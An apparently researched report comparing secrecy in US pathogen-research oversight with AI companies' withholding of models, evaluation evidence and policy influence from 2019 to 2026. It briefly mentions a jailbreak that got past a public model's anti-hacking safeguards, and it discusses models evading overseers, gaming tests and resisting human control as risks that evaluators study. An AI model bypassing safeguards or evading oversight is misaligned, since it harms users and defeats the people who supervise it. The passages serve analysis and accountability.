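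In 2023 the GAO recommended that the department define its terms more consistently and tell the public about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not made either change. It had acted on most of the GAO's other advice, since federal agencies had carried out all but nine of 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade.

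The department's website listed the four outcomes and described in general terms how the reviewers had weighed the risks. For two projects, the reviewers recommended changes but concluded that no safer method could answer the same question. The website did not cover the wider group of dual-use projects. In December 2024, agencies sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on the outcomes of their dual-use reviews and the precautions taken, but they did not make it public.

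Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told the auditors that they did not publish such information because no rule required it. Officials at the CDC and at the department's preparedness office supported publishing totals, such as how many projects they had turned down because of the risk, though the CDC officials said agencies should first consider security and private information. None of these answers resembles the 1947 memo on radiation experiments, in which an official asked for secrecy to avoid lawsuits. The department may have had little incentive to publish, since each published decision would give critics something to attack.

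The GAO also found that experts disagree about the value of the research. Of the eight it interviewed, seven said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Given this disagreement, the department's reasons for thinking a particular project was worth the risk mattered a great deal, and the public could not read them in full.

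### From Covid-19 to a ban

The Covid-19 pandemic made risky pathogen research a subject of national politics. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, where an institute had used NIH money for coronavirus research. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. One of the GAO's eight experts thought that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the other seven identified no outbreak that had definitely come from such work.

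In early 2020 Collins and Fauci took part in private discussions in which participants acknowledged that a laboratory leak was possible. The public learned of these discussions more than a year later, after a lawsuit forced the release of the messages. Meanwhile, several prominent scientists had publicly dismissed the idea. Scientists often discuss possibilities that they later reject, so the messages do not prove a cover-up, but by 2021 many people believed there had been one.

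In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them partly to concern about the Wuhan research. Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus for clarity but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that "the transparency is far from transparent", because the public would still not receive details of the projects under review. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) reports that he, Inglesby and a colleague still supported the rules in a newspaper essay that July.

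The 2024 rules were due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered his staff to revise or replace them within 120 days, and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear which rules applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline. The White House issued the replacement in July 2026, more than ten months late.

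### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These are:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
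- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list. The definition of serious harm includes information hazards, so an experiment could in principle fall under the ban because of what people might learn from it.

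A new independent body reviews any project that might produce one of the seven outcomes but is not clearly banned. The table compares this arrangement with the 2017 framework.

| | 2017 framework in practice | 2026 policy as written |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent, if the research could produce a listed outcome and serious harm |
| Reviewers | An unnamed group in the department | A single body with named members who have no conflicts of interest |
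| Riskiest research | Fundable if the benefits justified the risks | Not fundable |
| Public record | General descriptions of four projects | A yearly report on the body's recommendations |

The new policy meets Inglesby and Lipsitch's request on reviewers' names, but it requires only a yearly report, not an assessment published before each project receives money. The report must also leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety of the research, business secrets, intellectual property or sensitive personal information. Each exemption has a sensible purpose, but together they could cover most of the reasons for a decision, and no outside judge decides whether an omission is justified.

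The body is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can be members. It also gives the agency a recommendation, not a final decision. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote that funders would no longer be able to grade their own work. That will be true only if the agencies choose members who are willing to disagree with them.

Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might fall under the rules. The new body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, so it could comply without auditing any. If agencies received 20,000 negative answers in a year, auditing 25% would mean 5,000 audits, in addition to reviews that the body should normally finish within 90 days.

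A scientist who wrongly says that a project is harmless may lose funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project as risky faces only paperwork and delay. Careful scientists will therefore report too much or avoid the subject, much as uncertainty about restricted data encouraged nuclear physicists to stay silent.

Private research remains less visible. Universities that receive federal funds must report risky research paid for by others, but agencies will treat those reports as business secrets where appropriate. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar checks, and the administration says a wider ban would need new legislation.

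### Critics and unfinished rules

The government says the policy will restore public trust. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), promises rigorous and impartial evaluation by a "public-facing" body. It also states that it does not ban developing essential medical products.

Scientists who wanted stronger oversight still had reservations. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could be applied in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording supports his view, because almost any experiment on a microbe might change its stability or the hosts it can infect, so the scope of the ban depends on what officials count as serious harm. A footnote says they should weigh that harm against possible medical benefits,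 which makes the ban less absolute than it first appears.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to chill infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's warning could still be right even though the society represents scientists whose grants are at risk.

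The projects already on hold give its warning some support. According to a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the NIH was still suspending 40 projects it had paused in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Some others studied antibodies and did not use dangerous pathogens directly. A drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis could still do great harm, so some of the tuberculosis pauses may have been justified. But nobody can judge the individual decisions without seeing the reasons for them.

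Most of the policy has yet to be implemented. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, gave agencies until October to create the review body and until November to publish guidance, and kept the suspended projects on hold until both existed. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. There was no public sign of the review body's members. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

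The ban on funding is therefore in force, but the promised named reviewers, audits and annual reports are not yet in place. The NIH has proposed replacing its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA with rules covering all biohazards.

### Did secrecy protect the researchers?

Confidentiality probably protected some reviewers and applicants from abuse, and may have kept a few ideas from rivals. It protected officials more reliably, because nobody outside government could examine their decisions closely enough to identify mistakes. It also made the process unpredictable for applicants.

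It is harder to show that secrecy led to the ban. The first funding pause came in 2014, three years before the confidential reviews began, and followed well-publicised experiments and accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby, the best-known critics of the secrecy, did not campaign for a ban and supported the 2024 rules, which would have let reviewed research continue. The pandemic, the suspicion that a laboratory had caused it and the change of president all mattered more than the missing risk assessments.

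Secrecy still left the researchers with a weaker defence when the pandemic came. If HHS had published its reasons in 2019, scientists could have cited specific precautions, rejected plans and dissenting opinions as evidence that reviewers had taken the danger seriously. Some readers would have found the reasons unconvincing, and the experiments might have ended sooner. But that decision would have been based on known projects and their risks, whereas the 2025 suspension stopped work on pandemic viruses, tuberculosis and antibodies under a single order.

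## Withholding AI models and shaping AI law, 2019–2026

From 2017, a federal department decided which of the riskiest virus experiments it would fund, but no public body had similar authority over AI models. The companies that built the models decided what to release and publish, often citing safety when they held something back. As governments began to write rules for AI, these companies tried to influence the rules too.

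### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a program learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in plausible prose. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

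Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its results. The method was well known, so a propagandist with enough money could build a similar model, but most academics could not afford to. Newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release, which gave OpenAI far more publicity than a research paper normally gets. A month later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The publicity may have helped, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity.

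OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy it but decided against publishing. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, the people who worried least decided for everyone, and OpenAI's restraint delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

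In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Releasing the full model therefore added little danger. Large volumes of machine-written text appeared a few years later, from models that wrote much better. OpenAI had correctly identified the kind of harm but expected it from too weak a model. The delay set other researchers' work back by some months, and gave some of them time to study how to detect machine-written text.

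One author of the GPT-2 paper was Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Why laboratories began to publish less

OpenAI never released its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it from 2020. In March 2023 it left GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of the model's technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

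The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, and "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month delay. Current and former staff said the main purpose was to keep rivals from benefiting. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper that showed Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than competitors. The employee said it had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it gave companies time to fix the flaws first.

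If the employee's account is right, the paper on Gemini threatened only Google. Users would have been safer knowing about the weakness, so Bostrom would class the information as a hazard to its holder.

In 2023 Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding research. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would also keep its best methods secret.

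### The decision to withhold Mythos

In early 2026 a misconfigured website exposed a draft blog post revealing that Anthropic had built a model with unusual hacking skills. The draft warned that such models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and also wrote many working attacks.

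Anthropic described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

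For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details without revealing them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. Gregory Breit's committee had kept the original dates on withheld fission papers for a similar purpose.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected users. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source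 software.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. The table shows how access to these models changed over the following weeks, as the government intervened.

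| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, and later a few partners | Anthropic |
| 7 April | The launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No customers | Anthropic, after a government order |
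| 26 June | Selected American organisations, for Mythos 5 only | US Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The public again, through Fable 5 | Anthropic |

### Head starts and advertising

Anthropic's choice of partners favoured large firms. The launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic. The partners could repair their products with a tool their smaller competitors lacked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also sell access to Mythos through their cloud services once the free credits ran out. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

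But a repair to Windows or Apple's software protects everyone who uses it, so a company that wanted to protect the most people quickly would start with the most widely used software. The Linux Foundation's inclusion on the list fits that aim, since Linux runs most of the world's servers. However, many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and Anthropic gave open-source groups money equal to 4% of the value of the credits it offered.

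The announcement was also good advertising. It combined a warning that Mythos was too dangerous to sell widely with benchmark results in which it beat every earlier model at coding. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a description of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling commercially. The detail gave outsiders something to check, which OpenAI's critics had lacked in 2019, and also showed customers the abilities they were missing.

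Some experts thought Anthropic exaggerated the model's lead. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at a security company, said in June in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but "an incremental advance over other models that are already open".

On 21 October, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defended the delay. He was replying to criticism of the company by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, and he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when better safeguards were ready. Until then, only partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as quoted in *“I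 take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026).

This cost is plausible because AI companies overtake each other within months, so a model held back for four months may miss much of its best selling period. But only Anthropic knows how much it could have earned, and it used part of the delay to build safeguards that any safe release would have needed.

Defenders also had less than four months of early access before Fable 5 was released. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks by the announcement on 7 April, but the rest had nine weeks at most, and the 150 organisations invited on 2 June had a week or less. Their head start over attackers was longer if Fable 5's safeguards held, because the public version was then much less useful for hacking. But Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting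 flaws, so the restriction gave the earliest partners perhaps six months before a comparable tool was available elsewhere. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread, and their rapid spread supports its reason for giving defenders early access.

Unlike the tobacco companies, Anthropic held back its own product and gave something up by doing so, though it also gained publicity and closer ties with large customers.

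### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut the models down for everyone (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

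The government said someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from looking for software flaws. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could find too, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

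Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used. As with encryption in the 1990s, officials applied export law to something people could use without receiving a physical product. The department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of military use a factual basis, but it called a licence requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

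The order was also hard to check because officials did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* asked why they had acted against Anthropic alone if other models had the same weakness. In February the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so some people suspected that the order was a second punishment. The timing alone cannot prove that, and the government had let Fable 5 go ahead after testing it, according to a person close to the company. On 18 June a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) pressed Lutnick to explain the new use of export law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did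 not have to (S&P Global (2026)).

Security experts quickly objected. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders obey the rules and had just begun to rely on the models. They also said the weakness that Amazon researchers had reported existed in other leading models (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). China's Kimi 2.7 offered similar abilities, so foreign intelligence services did not need Fable 5.

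Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Many signatories worked for companies that used or sold such tools, so they had an interest as well as expertise. Others could test their point about rival models.

That point is also in tension with Anthropic's April warning, because if other models could do nearly as much, withholding Mythos had protected less than the company suggested. Both claims can be true, since the April warning was about a model without safeguards and the June dispute was about what one bypass could extract from a version with them. Still, Anthropic had said publicly that such a model could threaten national security, and officials then acted on a similar fear with much less precision.

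On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, another AI company announced that it was releasing its newest models first to a small group at the government's request, and that it had shared the group's names with officials. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

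By October Anthropic was offering security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, depending on their work. Qualified outsiders could now apply without an invitation to Glasswing.

### METR's redacted assessment

Companies can also withhold evidence about the risks of building a model, such as the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up until people can no longer supervise it. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

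METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, then examined the question from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

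METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed.

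METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. METR and Anthropic were both uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

Safety and commercial secrecy both give Anthropic a reason to make this redaction. To show convincingly that AI is speeding up research, a company would have to reveal which tasks it has automated, how it did so and how much computing it used. A competitor could then copy the methods and speed up too. Anthropic's owners would lose an advantage, and anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see a public danger. An observer cannot tell from the redaction which concern came first, and the company may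 not need to decide.

Outsiders can still ask whether someone could see the evidence without using it to build AI. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Britain, refused on 4 December because the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

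Byrne replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI firms put competition before public safety. His request is a better way to distinguish safety motives from commercial ones than arguing about intentions. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so sharing the report with it could speed up rivals only if the committee leaks. Committees do sometimes leak, and information is harder to protect when more people have it. But if Anthropic refuses even a supervised reading, its remaining reasons for secrecy will look mostly commercial.

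Some of the withheld information would not have helped a rival. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August report was less confident than the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under a factor of two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The admission of uncertainty contained no method that a competitor could copy, and the public needed it to judge how close the company was to its own warning threshold.

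METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research by then. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

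### What embedded evaluators can publish

The evaluation happened under new terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had access to its systems much like that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see the private material and report their reasoned conclusions.

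Anthropic cannot veto these reports, as the French technology site Clubic stressed (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Its November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

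Earlier reviewers had much weaker rights. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes of METR reviewed a different part of the August risk report, working from Anthropic's own text, under terms that let the company veto the review or cut any part. Anthropic did neither, and after its comments the reviewers made only minor changes to clarify the wording and improve their methodology (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Readers of that review have to trust that the prospect of a veto did not influence the draft. This is less of a problem for readers of the November report, but they still have to accept METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

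Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks this is a poor foundation for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the METR report, she argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for ordinary auditing. Accountants can check a company's books because their profession agrees on how to keep them, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would resist human control. Companies may also have trained their models to do well on the tests. Other experts need to see the evidence because the experts doing the checking might be using the wrong method.

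Her argument is strongest for evidence about a model's behaviour, such as failed tests and incidents, because this evidence would rarely help a competitor build a better model. It is harder to apply to the speed of research, where some of the evidence is also a trade secret. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepted METR's conclusion and regretted the redactions, had to rely on the evaluators' word that nothing in the data pointed to an approaching slowdown (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

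### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic had meanwhile also become the main company suspected of warning about AI's dangers so that governments would write rules its competitors could not afford to follow. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems his company was building.

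Amodei answered a week later that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. The law made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

Sacks's case did not meet the standard that Carpenter and Moss set. He named no policy that had moved away from the public interest because of Anthropic, and the exemption is hard to explain if the aim was to burden small firms. He also had his own interests as a venture capitalist with many investments in AI companies.

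Amodei's answer does not rebut the narrower charge that SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. The law mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, so it cost Anthropic less than it cost large rivals with weaker safety practices. A rule can raise competitors' costs in this way even if it exempts every start-up. Whether that counts against the law depends on whether its requirements are worthwhile, and a company that adopts a good practice early should not have to oppose requiring it of others.

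Anthropic also supported export controls on advanced chips, which hold back Chinese developers but not Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip controls because nothing stronger seemed possible, and admitted that these measures were not enough.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that month, in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", that safety advocates complained the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators of AI models would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic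 risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

Each of these provisions could suit a large AI company. Without licences, a developer might choose a lenient evaluator. A court test for imminent danger puts the burden of proof on the government, which would depend on the company for much of its evidence. METR's experience shows that a company may want to keep much of that evidence private. Overriding state laws would replace rules that companies found demanding with one set they had helped write.

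There is also a public-interest case for the court test. In June the government had shut down Anthropic's models with an unpublished letter and no review by other agencies. A law that let officials stop a release without persuading a judge would make such orders easier, including orders against a company that had offended the president. But the word "imminent" in the test is a problem, because the dangers that worry Anthropic most, such as a loss of control over AI research, may not look imminent until it is too late to stop them.

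Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Calvin responded on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. In the reply defending the Mythos delay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's criticism better.

In 2026, safety advocates made almost the opposite charge to Sacks's. He had accused Anthropic of seeking heavy rules to keep out newcomers, whereas they accused it of weakening rules that would bind it, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Their evidence is stronger than his because the draft is the company's own text. But a draft also reflects what the company thinks Congress will pass, and in October 2026 the Republican Congress had shown little interest in regulating AI.

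### Companies that oppose regulation

The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and the survey of news articles by Birhane and colleagues found that industry influence usually leads to fewer or weaker rules. Most of the industry's lobbying therefore does not fit the picture of firms that frighten governments into regulating. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a way in which companies exert influence, 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named academic capture, in which industry money shapes what researchers study.

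In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI models. Time reported the next month that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose models like its own should not count as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

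In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The largest companies' opposition to regulation suggests that fear of AI is not an industry strategy to win protective rules.

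Anthropic can still be seeking an advantage for itself when its rivals oppose it, so the better test is whether it accepts limits on itself. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, to keep people involved in their development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, have called for a law.

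Anthropic says it has begun to follow the principles voluntarily, and it and OpenAI have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. A British MP asked ministers about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, but the answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not mention a pause. A legal speed limit would bind Anthropic and every other company, and if METR's estimate is right, it would slow a company that has recently doubled its pace. The limit would also make it harder for slower companies to catch up, so regulators would need their own evidence to decide where to set it, including the kind that Anthropic redacted in November.

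## How far the precedents apply to AI

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 used ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated the model, replied that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, while OpenAI was taking several months. Other writers on AI have looked for guidance in the histories of nuclear weapons, encryption and genetic engineering.

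### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

A publication helps attackers only if they have the skill to use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It therefore matters most to people who could apply a discovery but could not have made it. Who benefits also depends on what is published, since a paper mainly helps groups that can write their own code, while a finished model helps people who could not afford to train one.

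The same two conditions apply to defenders, who also need a working defence and a way to spread it. The table compares five kinds of knowledge on those points, using examples from Shevlane and Dafoe.

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How hard is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Easy, through automatic updates |
| A flaw in master-key locks | Only a different lock system | Hard, building by building |
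| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine | Slow, even when a vaccine exists |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | Nothing to spread |
| How to fake a voice with AI | Detectors, or new ways to confirm identity | Hard, because people must change their habits |

In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In Blaze's field, computer security, researchers expect makers to repair a published flaw, but locks can't be updated automatically.

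Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembled the locks. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and few people would want to stop recognising one another by voice to prevent such fraud. Detection also has limits. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect. Companies such as Facebook could also make many defensive discoveries themselves, so they would learn less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

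That conclusion fits some kinds of AI research better than others. When a model finds flaws in software, maintainers can patch them, so the same criteria favour giving maintainers the findings quickly, as long as they can keep up. Evidence that a model evades its overseers would help regulators a great deal and most criminals little. The argument therefore supports withholding a finished model more than withholding the results of safety tests. Someone must also estimate these effects, and a company that does so for its own product has a conflict of interest.

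Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This keeps laboratories from using one another as an excuse, but it works only if the others follow the same rule. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie doubted that other laboratories would withhold their results. A laboratory deciding alone still needs to know how long its silence would keep the result from being published.

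### RAND's four analogues

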